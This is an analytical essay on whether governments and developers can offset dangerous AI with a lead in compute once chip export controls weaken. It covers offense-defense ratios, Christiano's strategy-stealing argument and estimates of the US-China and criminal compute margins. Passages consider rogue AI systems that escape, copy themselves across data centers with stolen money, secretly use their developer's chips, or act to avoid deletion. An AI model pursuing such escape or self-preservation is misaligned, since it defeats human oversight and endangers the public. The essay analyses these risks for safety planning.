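# Can defenders rely on having more compute once chip controls stop blocking dangerous AI?

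## What does it mean to rely on having more compute instead of denying it to others?

Compute is the computing power used to build and run AI models, measured in chips or in operations (individual additions and multiplications). Since October 2022 the United States has restricted foreign sales of the most advanced AI chips, on the reasoning that no one can build or run the most powerful models without them. These controls are becoming less effective. If they fail, governments and responsible developers will still own far more compute than a terrorist group does, and they could use the surplus to find software flaws before attackers do, for example, or to design treatments for a new disease. Relying on this surplus means protecting people after hostile groups have obtained dangerous AI, whereas the chip controls are meant to stop those groups from obtaining it.

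### Compute, and how governments restrict it

Developers spend compute on training and on inference. Training produces the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, using an enormous body of data until the model performs well. It is expensive and happens roughly once per model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, put the cloud computing cost of training OpenAI's GPT-3 at $4.6 million or more in 2020, and cite a reported figure of up to $100 million for GPT-4 three years later. Inference means running the finished model. Every answer and every line of code uses a little compute, and the owner can run as many copies at once as the available chips allow.

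Training compute largely determines how capable a model is, though skilled engineers matter too, and inference compute determines how much work it does. This division is less clear than it used to be. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a study of AI in cyber operations from CNAS, a Washington think tank, points out that the most powerful capabilities increasingly depend on heavy computation while the model runs, including by letting it run longer.

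Chip controls act at the start of this chain. Only a few firms can perform certain steps in making or selling advanced AI chips. Each such step is a compute chokepoint, where a government can restrict access by regulating those firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, issued the first broad rule on October 7, 2022, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) followed a year later. A seller needs a license to ship a covered chip to a restricted destination, and BIS can refuse to grant one. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, the aim has been to limit the compute that companies headquartered in China can use to develop and deploy frontier AI, for both military and civilian purposes. BIS's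 *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but BIS tightened the rules again in November 2026.

Denial means keeping an actor from getting enough compute to train or run a dangerous model. The American controls apply it mainly to one rival state. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should apply it to terrorists as well. It compares AI chips to uranium and says states should know where the chips are and stop people from smuggling them.

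Four things make denying compute to others less effective over time. More efficient algorithms achieve the same performance with fewer operations. Together with cheaper hardware, they cut the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, according to Pilz and colleagues. Restricted buyers also get chips from smugglers or from manufacturers that the controls do not bind. Some developers publish their models' parameters, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023, and nobody can recall such an open-weight model once others have copied it. Finally, a spy agency or a well-organized criminal group may steal the parameters from a developer's computers and so get the model without paying to train it.

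Renting chips abroad, like smuggling them, is a way around export controls. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Chinese companies in the mid-2020s could not lawfully buy the best American chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the ranking of chip importers, and some of the chips probably went on to China. BIS (2026) said the November 2026 rule was meant to prevent companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centers in third countries.

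### An absolute limit or a relative lead

That rule also shows what denial requires. A seller now needs a license to ship covered chips to a data center if it knows the center will provide more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a regulatory measure of chip power, to companies headquartered in Macau or any of 22 listed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit is absolute, so it stays the same whether American companies own ten thousand such chips or ten million.

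Superiority works differently, and two inequalities show how. Let *A* be the attacker's compute and *T* the smallest amount with which anyone can train a dangerous model. Denial holds as long as

*A* < *T*.

The defenders' compute appears nowhere in that line. (Defenders here are the governments and developers who try to prevent harm from AI, together with the AI systems that work for them as intended.) Call their compute *D*. Superiority protects people as long as

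*D* / *A* ≥ *R*,

where *D* / *A* is the compute margin and *R* is the number of units that defenders must spend to offset one unit of the attacker's. Now it is *T* that has dropped out.

Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model takes 10²⁵ operations to train, that a criminal group can perform 10²⁴, and that the defenders can perform 10²⁷. Denial works because the group has only a tenth of the compute it needs. Then researchers publish a training method that is ten times as efficient. *T* drops to 10²⁴, and the group can train the model without buying more chips. The defenders still have 1,000 times as much compute as the group, and the discovery also improves what they can build, which matters a great deal to the case for superiority. Whether a margin of 1,000 is enough depends on *R*. If *R* is 50, the defenders have twenty times the margin they need, but if *R* is 5,000, they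 have only a fifth of it.

The inequalities are too simple for models that attackers copy instead of training. For a downloaded or stolen model, the relevant threshold is the compute needed to run it, which is far less than the compute needed to train it. Both sides may then have the same model, so the defenders' lead in training compute gives them little advantage against it. They still have more compute for inference, so they can run more copies or faster ones, as Pilz and colleagues note. For some tools, *T* was low from the start. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Tools of that type could help in making biological weapons, and a limit on large amounts of compute never did much to restrict them.

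Relying on superiority also means assuming that the hostile group has a dangerous model and may use it, so defenders must offset each attempt wherever it lands. Where denial works, the group has no such model, and a hospital or a water company doesn't need to do anything about it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organizations that lag behind in cyber security, points out that results about what happens when both sides invest more assume that companies do invest in defense. An attacker who invests something has the advantage over a defender who invests nothing. *D* therefore includes only the compute that is actually used for defense, not all the chips in friendly countries.

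Not everyone accepts that concession. Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread freely if it favors defense, and restrict it if it favors offense and the harm could be catastrophic. They would restrict AI that can engineer pathogens or attack critical infrastructure. Pilz and colleagues are more hopeful about defending with the leading models, but they also want governments to step in early where a capability heavily favors the attacker. In practice, relying on having more compute can overlap with denying it to others. A chip control that leaks may fail to keep *A* below *T* but still keep *A* smaller than it would otherwise be, which widens the margin.

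### The offense-defense ratio

The offense-defense ratio, *R*, is the number of units of resources a defender must spend to offset one unit that the attacker spends. Offsetting a unit means bringing the expected harm back down to what it was before the attacker spent that unit. A ratio above 1 favors the attacker, a ratio below 1 favors the defender, and a ratio of 1 favors neither.

Much of security studies uses the inverse ratio. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an army must spend $3 to overcome every $1 of defenses, their ratio is 3, and a high number means that defense is easy. Dividing the defender's cost by the attacker's gives about one third for the same situation. Anyone applying a figure from that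 literature to compute margins has to invert it first, or the conclusion will be backwards.

Other writers give no number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad assessment of the risks of AI, defines the balance as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders, and mentions a study suggesting that biology currently favors offense. This leaves open whether the ratio is 2 or 2 million. Defenders with a thousand times more compute could overcome a ratio of 2, but not one of 2 million.

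Missile defense shows how a ratio can rise above 1. An attacker who builds one more missile can aim it at any city. If each of the defender's short-range interceptors covers only one area, the defender must add one at every city the missile might hit, because the target isn't known in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Cold War program meant to make nuclear missiles obsolete by intercepting them. The United States spent heavily on it but never got a defense that could stop every missile. Computer networks pose a similar problem. CNAS describes defenders who must secure a vast attack surface, meaning all the points where someone could break in, against attackers who need to succeed only once.

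The ratio also differs between fields, and it can shift as both sides spend more, since the ten-thousandth unit of defense may add much less protection than the first. Pilz and colleagues cite a review of military scenarios that found this shift varies widely. Compute can't substitute for some parts of defense. If a factory needs three months to produce a vaccine, more chips won't make it arrive sooner, so a ratio counted in compute has no meaning for that step.

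### Three kinds of opponent

The defenders' margin is the ratio of their compute to a rogue actor's, so it depends on who the rogue actor is. A rogue actor is a state, group or person who would use AI to cause large-scale harm, and its budget could be anything from a government's to what one person can charge to a credit card.

Defenders have the smallest margin against a rival state. A state can fund its own chip industry, rent compute abroad and use spies to try to steal model weights, and Pilz and colleagues expect authoritarian states to be able to train models much closer to the frontier than individuals can. But a state also has its own data centers to lose, so Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence between the great powers, in which each side can sabotage the other's AI projects. Having more compute would be one of several protections.

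A criminal or terrorist group is poorer by orders of magnitude, so here the margin is widest. It does not follow that the danger is small. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise, made sarin gas and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring over 5,000. Export rules of the present kind barely touch such a group. It can download an open-weight model and rent a few dozen chips, which is nowhere near 750 and need not involve a listed country. Denial is weak against this opponent and the margin is enormous, which puts nearly the whole weight on the offense-defense ratio. (Some cases sit in between. North Korea, a state, has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, much as a criminal gang would.)

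A rogue AI system, one that pursues ends its operators did not authorize, begins with no chips of its own. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine one that copies itself into scattered data centers and covers its costs with stolen money. Such a system would have little compute at first but might gain more. A rogue system could also be running on the defenders' own machines, which is worse for them than it looks because every unit of compute it takes over reduces *D* as well as increasing *A*.

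Before defenders can rely on having more compute instead of denying it to others, they need to know how large their advantage is over each of these opponents, and how long it will last as algorithms improve and open-weight models trail the leaders. They also need to know who controls the compute counted as theirs, and whether its owners would use it for defense if asked. They need at least a rough estimate of the offense-defense ratio in cybersecurity, where researchers can run tests, and in biology, where they can't test the worst cases. The hardest question may be how much of defense more chips can't speed up, such as the time a hospital takes to install a software fix or a factory takes to fill the first vial.

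## Why might a lead in compute protect people?

The case for compute superiority, meaning a large lead in compute, starts from the premise that when a cheaper training method lets a small group afford a dangerous model, it also lets defenders build better models.

### Falling costs help the leaders too

Pilz and colleagues put this into a simple model. An actor spends *i* dollars on compute. Hardware turns the dollars into operations, and algorithms turn the operations into performance, which here means something directly measurable, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. Call the hardware step *f*ₕ and the algorithm step *f*ₐ. Performance is then

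*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

Both steps become more efficient over time. A given level of performance therefore costs less each year, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). A fixed budget also buys a better model each year (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large developer, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. Any model above a certain performance has a new capability, X, which nobody can reach at first. The large developer reaches it after one round of improvements, the company after another, and the individual eventually. By then the large developer has moved far beyond X and may have discovered a further capability, Y, that the others can't reach yet. Something similar happened with GPT-3. Two years after OpenAI trained it, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price, and a year later OpenAI had GPT-4.

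If X is dangerous, the biggest spenders should therefore meet it first, and they have some time to prepare before anyone else can train a model that has it. The paper doesn't estimate how long, but its model allows a rough calculation. Suppose the cost of a fixed performance halves every *τ* months, and the leader's budget is *G* times the attacker's. The attacker then reaches the same performance later by

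*τ* × log₂ *G* months.

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that operations per dollar double about every two years and that the operations needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halve every nine months. Together these halve the cost about every six and a half months. A group with a thousandth of the leader's budget would be almost five and a half years behind. If the leader's budget were ten times larger again, the delay would grow by less than two years, because it depends on the logarithm of *G*. So even an enormous lead in compute buys a fairly modest lead in time. (Other kinds of AI improve at other rates, and the calculation assumes that both sides keep their budgets constant.)

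In practice, the leaders have widened the gap by increasing their budgets. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest spenders. Leading developers also keep some improvements to themselves. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon design some of their own chips, and probably pay less to use them than outside customers do. Pilz and colleagues warn that spending can't grow exponentially for long, though they expect the growth to extend the lead for a while.

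Defenders could use the time to search for software flaws and to have their better models detect intrusions and disinformation automatically. Governments could also prepare in ways that need no AI, such as controlling laboratory equipment and having companies screen orders for synthetic DNA.

### Where a better model stops helping

The performance effect weakens when a task has a ceiling or steeply diminishing returns. Computers have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer who spends more on that task gains almost nothing. Meanwhile, the access effect continues, and everyone else catches up. If attackers need only modest skill to cause some harm, and defenders gain little from any further skill, a lead in training compute will stop mattering quite early. Pilz and colleagues think leaders could keep an advantage despite a ceiling, because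 they would still have more compute for inference.

A more serious exception is a field where attacking is easier than defending. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AI that predicts the behavior of proteins. A very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. The attacker can use any agent that works, but the defender has to find a treatment for that particular agent, and a better model doesn't make these tasks equally hard.

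If a model's parameters are published or stolen, the head start ends at once, even if the calculation above predicts that it will last years. A developer may also waste the time it has to prepare because it doesn't know its model is dangerous. Without rigorous testing, some capabilities may be discovered only after many people have access to the model, including people who want to misuse it.

Pilz and colleagues' model is conceptual, and its curves are meant to show directions, not how steep the changes are. They did not test whether anyone can turn a better AI model into better protection. Their reasoning gives good grounds for expecting large spenders to encounter most dangers first. They claim only that those spenders might be able to build a defense in time, depending on the offense-defense ratio and how far ahead they are.

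### How many copies a rival can run

Lennart Heim, who wrote the compute-efficiency paper with Pilz and Brown, argued in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that total compute still matters even when a rival has a model as good as anyone's. American export controls had not stopped Chinese developers such as DeepSeek from building models close to the best American ones. Heim thought this unsurprising, because even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. A country with much less compute can still concentrate enough of it on one important project. He compared such a country to a factory with few production lines, which may well make excellent products but can't make many of them.

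A shortage of compute still matters after a model has been trained. Heim likens AI systems in use to "virtual employees", whose number depends on the chips available to run them. A country with less compute can run fewer of them, train fewer models at once and support fewer leading companies. On this view, a control that fails to stop a rival from developing a dangerous model can still be worth keeping, because it limits how much work the rival can do with that model.

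Heim was writing about economic competition between two states, but the same reasoning applies to attacks. If one copy of a stolen hacking model needs eight chips, a group with 80 chips can run ten copies, while defenders who set aside 80,000 chips can run 10,000. That difference matters a lot when harm grows with the amount of work, as it does if each copy searches a different company's network for a way in. It matters much less when one good answer is enough, as it would be if a single copy could work out how to make a dangerous pathogen.

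### With 99 percent of the resources

Paul Christiano makes a more general argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), an essay about AI systems that pursue goals people don't share. Suppose such systems control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. Can people expect to keep about 99% of the influence over the long-run future?

Christiano takes his reasoning from Jessica Taylor. If the people are divided into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI and equally good at gaining influence, then 100 equal players are competing for a fixed total of influence. By symmetry, each should expect 1% of it, so the human groups together should expect 99%.

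The symmetry depends on Christiano's assumption that for any strategy the AI could use to gain influence, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that gains about as much. People don't yet know what they want in the long run, so the influence has to be flexible, meaning that they can decide later what to use it for.

The name comes from a proof about certain board games in which an extra move can never hurt. Suppose the second player had a sure way of winning. The first player could make any opening move and then follow the same method as if moving second. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such method. The proof doesn't identify any good moves. Similarly, Christiano's assumption requires that a matching strategy exist, not that people wait for the AI to act and then imitate it.

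In the clearest case, a rogue system earns money by running a business, and an AI that works for people can run the same kind of business and give them the profits. The majority can also copy strategies that depend on numbers, such as cooperating with everyone who shares its values, which a minority can't do. The assumption amounts to an offense-defense ratio of about 1, because a group of equal size is enough to match the AI.

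Christiano thinks the assumption is close enough to true to act on while looking for ways it could fail, and he lists eleven of them.

### How much superiority is enough?

One item on Christiano's list is that people care about many things besides their influence over the distant future. If the AI devotes everything to gaining influence and people devote only a tenth of their resources to it, he says, the AI might end up with 10% of the influence instead of 1%. If the AI starts with 1% of the resources, people put in 9.9 units for each unit the AI puts in, which gives the AI about 9% of the total.

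The same is true of chips that no one uses for defense. None of these writers says how large a lead would be enough, but a simple condition follows from the inequality introduced earlier. Let *M* be the compute margin counted over everything the defenders own, *s* the share of their compute that they spend on defense, and *k* the offense-defense ratio (the earlier *R*). Superiority suffices when

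*s* × *M* > *k*.

If the margin is 1,000 and defenders spend 1% of their compute on defense, they spend ten units for every unit the attacker spends. The defense then holds only if *k* is below 10. If *k* is 50, they have to spend more than 5%.

The condition assumes that the attacker uses all its compute for the attack. That is reasonable for a terrorist group but not for a state, which needs most of its compute for other things. If a rival state and the defenders devote equal shares of their compute to attack and defense, the shares cancel out and *M* alone has to exceed *k*. Heim attributes 77% of compute to the United States and 12% to China, which makes *M* a little over 6.

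The number of attackers also matters. As training gets cheaper, more groups can afford a dangerous model, so *M* should be measured against their combined compute. If 100 groups of equal size attack instead of one, a margin of 1,000 shrinks to 10, and defenders who use 1% of their compute for defense have only a tenth as much for that purpose as the attackers have in total. But some defensive work protects against all attackers at once. A company that fixes a flaw in its software doesn't need to fix it again for the next attacker, so *k* may fall as the number of attackers rises.

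Model quality also affects *k*, because a better model achieves more in an hour on the same chip. A defender with a better model than the attacker needs fewer units of compute to offset each of the attacker's. A value of *k* measured when both sides have the same model may therefore be wrong when they have different ones, and vice versa.

The condition leaves out time. Suppose defenders need 18 months to develop a protective measure and get it to everyone who needs it, but attackers will have the dangerous model in 12 months. People will then have no protection for six months, even if *s* × *M* is a million.

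The condition *s* × *M* > *k* also leaves out everything else a defense needs, such as laboratories, factories and legal permission. Pilz and colleagues point out that automatic cyber defenses may need access to sensitive networks and authority to act without asking a human. An AI that protects people from manipulation might have to read their private messages. More chips won't help defenders who can't get permission for these things. The condition is therefore best read as a test that superiority has to pass where compute limits the defense, and passing it doesn't prove that people are safe.

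### Moves that defenders can't copy

Christiano's argument is about who ends up with influence, which is different from protecting people from harm. Taylor's symmetry argument applies to a fixed total, where one player's gain is another's loss. But a group that releases a deadly pathogen may gain no influence at all. Defenders could copy the attacker's strategy perfectly by learning to make the same pathogen, and this would save no one. If the attack destroys half of everything, defenders who keep 99% of the remainder have less than half of the original total.

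Threats cause trouble for the same reason. Christiano imagines a world where 99% of the powerful agents have one set of values and 1% have another. The 1% might threaten to destroy the world unless the two sides split it evenly. The majority can't make the same threat, because it would lose far more than the minority by carrying it out. Christiano isn't sure how serious the problem is, but he can imagine it being a big deal.

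People are also more fragile than software in some ways. They need air, food and functioning ecosystems, and an AI that cares about none of these could threaten to release a plague. Christiano notes that AI may be fragile too, since it depends on complicated infrastructure that people can damage. People could also be vulnerable to persuasion. If a loyal AI does whatever a certain person wants, an attacker can try to change what that person wants instead of defeating the AI. The person could avoid this by talking to almost nobody, but few people would accept that.

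Christiano worries less about reckless actors, who take risks that careful people refuse to take, because causing human extinction on purpose seems to him much easier than causing it by accident. That makes deliberate killers, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the main concern. The argument for superiority therefore has to work against people whose methods defenders would never want to copy.

The law and ordinary decency limit defenders even when they could gain by ignoring both. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes this point about out-of-control AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can) in a 2022 introduction to the subject, which Max Ra quotes in a comment. Such systems could steal resources, deceive people and institutions, and start wars, pandemics or blackouts. Well-behaved systems would have to do without these methods. They would also have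 to coordinate many people who want different things, a problem that a rogue system avoids. These differences raise *k* in the condition, and they delay any defense that needs many countries or companies to agree.

Wei Dai, debating the essay with Christiano in the comments under *The strategy-stealing assumption*, argued that a rogue system could exploit the kind of safe AI Christiano hopes to build, one that respects its users' wishes and accepts correction. An AI that defers to its users will repeat their mistakes, such as failing to adopt a complicated strategy because they don't understand it well enough. Christiano replied that users could give broad instructions, such as to make money and leave them in control of it, and that the AI would know as much as any rogue system about which resources were useful. Dai still thought Christiano was interpreting users' "short-term preferences"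 narrowly when arguing that the AI would be safe, and broadly when arguing that it could compete.

All of this depends on defenders having AI they can trust. Christiano thinks the most important way his assumption could fail is if they can't build it. If people can make AI powerful but can't control its goals, building a very powerful AI is a good strategy only for someone who doesn't care what it does. Defenders might own 99% of the world's chips and still be afraid to run their best models on them. Pilz and colleagues share this concern, and add that leading developers may lose some of their lead if they put safety ahead of new capabilities.

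### What cautious actors can do with a lead

Christiano says at the end of his essay that a large coalition can simply stop a small group from doing something bad, without having to copy it. If an unscrupulous group grows faster because it breaks rules that everyone else keeps, the others can agree to act against it. If an AI gains by saving everything while people spend, the majority can tax savings. This is a stronger argument for superiority than the one about symmetry, because the majority doesn't need a matching move for everything an attacker might do. But it does need to find the attacker in time and act together.

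Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, describes a dilemma he calls the deployment problem. A developer close to building very powerful AI could cause a catastrophe by moving too fast, but if it moves too slowly, someone less careful may get there first. He hopes that at every stage the cautious developers and governments together will be strong enough to contain the incautious developers, either by preventing them from using a dangerous system or by preventing the system from doing serious damage. His *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis* works through the choices facing an imaginary leading company, Magma, and an imaginary international regulator, IAIA, which he admits is unlike any actor that exists today.

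Once cautious developers have systems they have good reason to trust, Karnofsky would want them to use those systems quickly. Trusted AI could find and repair security flaws, help researchers make the next generation safer, and help governments look for dangerous projects around the world. A rogue AI trying to earn money for its own purposes would also have to compete with equally capable trusted AIs already doing the work, and it would have a harder time winning allies. That competition would help protect people even if nobody had detected the rogue AI.

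The first attempts might also come early, while rogue systems are still weak. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay from July 2025, observes that an AI expecting its developer to replace or delete it may prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. If so, people would probably face systems weaker than their defenses before they faced stronger ones, and could learn from the failed attempts. But a large lead will not deter an AI that reasons like this, so defenders would have to defeat it.

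Much of what a coalition would do with its lead, such as finding dangerous projects and shutting them down, is still denial, even if the authorities use their own AI instead of export licenses. Seth Herd, commenting on the same essay, concludes that the only workable long-term strategy is probably to prevent such AI from spreading or to have someone benevolent take control. Monitoring is also hardest where chip controls are weakest. A large training run needs a data center that inspectors can look for, but a group running a downloaded model on a few dozen chips looks much like any small business.

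Some developers may not want to join a coalition of cautious ones. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), Karnofsky, who had by then joined the AI developer Anthropic, said that too many AI companies actually want to race. He rejected the common idea that every company would like to slow down and races only because the others do. He still put the odds of things going well at roughly 50-50 even if people remain reckless. But a cautious coalition would have to stay ahead of companies that don't share its worries while spending time on safety work that those companies skip. Karnofsky had earlier considered a favorable case, in which making a powerful system safe takes only about 10% more effort than making a dangerous one. He found even that nerve-wracking, because so many developers might skip the extra work.

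## How large is the margin, and how fast does it shrink?

The United States has roughly seven times as much AI compute as China, and probably more than ten thousand times as much as a criminal group could rent. That advantage gives it a head start in training of a few months to several years. The head start disappears if the attacker can copy a finished model, but the advantage in running models lasts longer.

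### A rival state

Researchers add up chips of different kinds by converting them into H100-equivalents. They divide the number of operations a chip can perform per second by the number an Nvidia H100 can perform, then multiply by the number of chips. For example, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. It was published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI and is the source of many public figures on who has how much compute.

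Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The US margin is therefore a little over 7 to 1. Heim's shares from 2025 gave a little over 6 to 1. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers a dataset of large chip clusters, gave shares of 75% and 15%, or 5 to 1. These sources count different things, so the higher 2026 margin doesn't show that the gap is widening.

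Five American companies hold nearly as large a share as the whole country. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has around 25% of everything sold since 2022, by the count in Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*

Smuggling makes China's total compute uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding up cases in which chips allegedly left legal supply chains gave a median of 530,000, while multiplying the number of dealers in China by what each might sell gave 700,000. The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch AI allowed for detection rates from 10% to 80%. CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated about 140,000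 smuggled chips for 2024 alone, close to Epoch AI's 169,000 for that year.

Epoch AI's figures imply that China obtained another 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories, which would bring its total to between 1.5 and 2.8 million. If the United States has 72% of a world stock of about 20 million, it has roughly 14 million, or 5 to 10 times as many as China.

Renting could change the margin much more. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies have remote access to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, out of about 16 million that American cloud providers hold. At the lower end, counting the rented chips as China's leaves the United States with about 5 times as much compute as China. At the upper end, China would be using more compute than the United States. The 9 million is a ceiling on what might remain after American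 AI labs have rented their share, and other customers must be using much of it. Cloud providers can also cut off access to rented chips, but no one can do this with smuggled ones. The November 2026 rule on remote access should reduce the amount of compute Chinese companies rent if companies obey it.

China's own factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* nevertheless assumes that China's share of the world's compute will rise to around 15% by 2031, with about 5% in Europe and 11% in other countries outside the United States. That would leave the United States with 69%, a margin of 4.6 to 1 over China. So the margin against China is small, but it changes slowly unless renting is near the ceiling.

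### A criminal or terrorist group

A group of this kind can get whatever compute it can buy or steal. A training run of 10²³ operations costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026). The largest run whose size Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 5,000 times as many. A group with $10 million might narrow that gap to a factor of about 200 if it could also find people who know how to train a large model.

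Running a model is cheaper than training one. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a group that spends $1 million a year can keep 57 running day and night, and one that spends $10 million can keep 570. The United States has 14 million H100-equivalents, which is about 250,000 times as many as the first group and 25,000 times as many as the second.

Theft can add to this. AI companies give paying customers a secret key that lets their software use a model, and anyone who steals the key can run the model at the customer's expense. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of credit. *Attackers steal METR API key and consume AI credits*, from the security vendor GajShield, puts the loss at about $600,000. At $2 per chip per hour, that would rent about 400 chips for a month.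 But the thieves could only use the AI company's model on the company's own machines, where the company could monitor their requests and cancel the key.

Buying smuggled chips makes less sense for a group like this. In one case that Epoch AI collected, a broker arranged an order of 2,400 chips for $120 million. That is $50,000 per chip, enough to rent an H100 for almost three years. Smuggling operations range from a college student who moved six chips to employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth, or about 80,000 chips by Epoch AI's conversion. The big networks supply companies, and a terrorist group would need a company's budget to buy from them.

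### An escaped AI system

Estimates of how much compute an escaped AI system could gather are mostly guesswork. It would start with none and would have to rent or steal chips, as a criminal group does, so the defenders' margin over it would at first be about as large as their margin over such a group.

Unlike most criminals, it could put nearly all its income into growth. Suppose that one copy needs eight H100s, which cost $140,000 a year at the same rental price. If each copy earns twice that, by fraud or by honest work, it can pay for a second copy. To reach 1% of the world's AI compute, or 200,000 chips, the system would have to double between 14 and 15 times, and by then it would owe $3.5 billion a year in rent. It could spread the bill over many false names, but earning that much without anyone noticing would be hard. (North Korea has managed to steal billions, so the sum isn't absurd.)

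A rogue system could have far more compute if it stayed in its developer's data centers than if it escaped. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI's data centers have the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. If a rogue system secretly used 1% of that compute, it would have the equivalent of 17,000 H100s, about thirty times what the $10 million criminal group can rent. If it took over all of it, it would have nearly as much compute as China, and the defenders' margin would fall to about 7.5.

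### How many years the lead in training is worth

The earlier formula for the leader's head start also works with an annual factor in place of a halving time. If better algorithms and better data divide the compute needed for a fixed capability by *g* every year, an attacker with 1/*M* of the leader's compute reaches that capability after

*t* = ln *M* / ln *g* years.

For *M* = 1,000, the delay is 6.3 years if *g* is 3, 3.9 years if *g* is 6, and 1.7 years if *g* is 60. All three values of *g* come from serious attempts to measure it.

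The lowest estimate comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 3 a year. At this rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 two years later, to use an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The 2024 study covers only pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and leaves out later refinements.

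Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at 6. Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, are hard to use over long periods because models soon get nearly every answer right. Ho and colleagues therefore put 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimated both from 1,324 scores of 179 models. Then they related capability *C* to training compute *F*:

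*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

Here *k* measures how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. A comparison of models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of *e* to the power 0.297/0.168, or about 6.

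Most of the uncertainty is in *k*. Ho and colleagues had only three suitable families of models, and the annual factor was about 4 with one and about 20 with another. Their full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. When *k* is small, the formula has extra compute account for less of the improvement and better methods account for the rest.

The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each of about a dozen score levels, the analysis finds the least compute anyone had used to reach that level and calculates how fast this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The minimum fell by a factor of about 60 a year on a weighted average across the levels, and by a factor of 16 at the median. The author guessed that the factor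 for the following year would be 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

In the comments on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that the detailed results ranged from about 1.2× a year to more than 19,000×. The critic also suspected that two models had distorted the result, because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for poor methods. The author removed both and still got an average of 44× and a median of 16×, and the critic withdrew that point. Other objections remained. Later developers may tune their models to the tests, and newer models rely more on inference compute, which a count of training compute leaves out. Even so, the critic expected the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model to fall about thirteenfold in a year.

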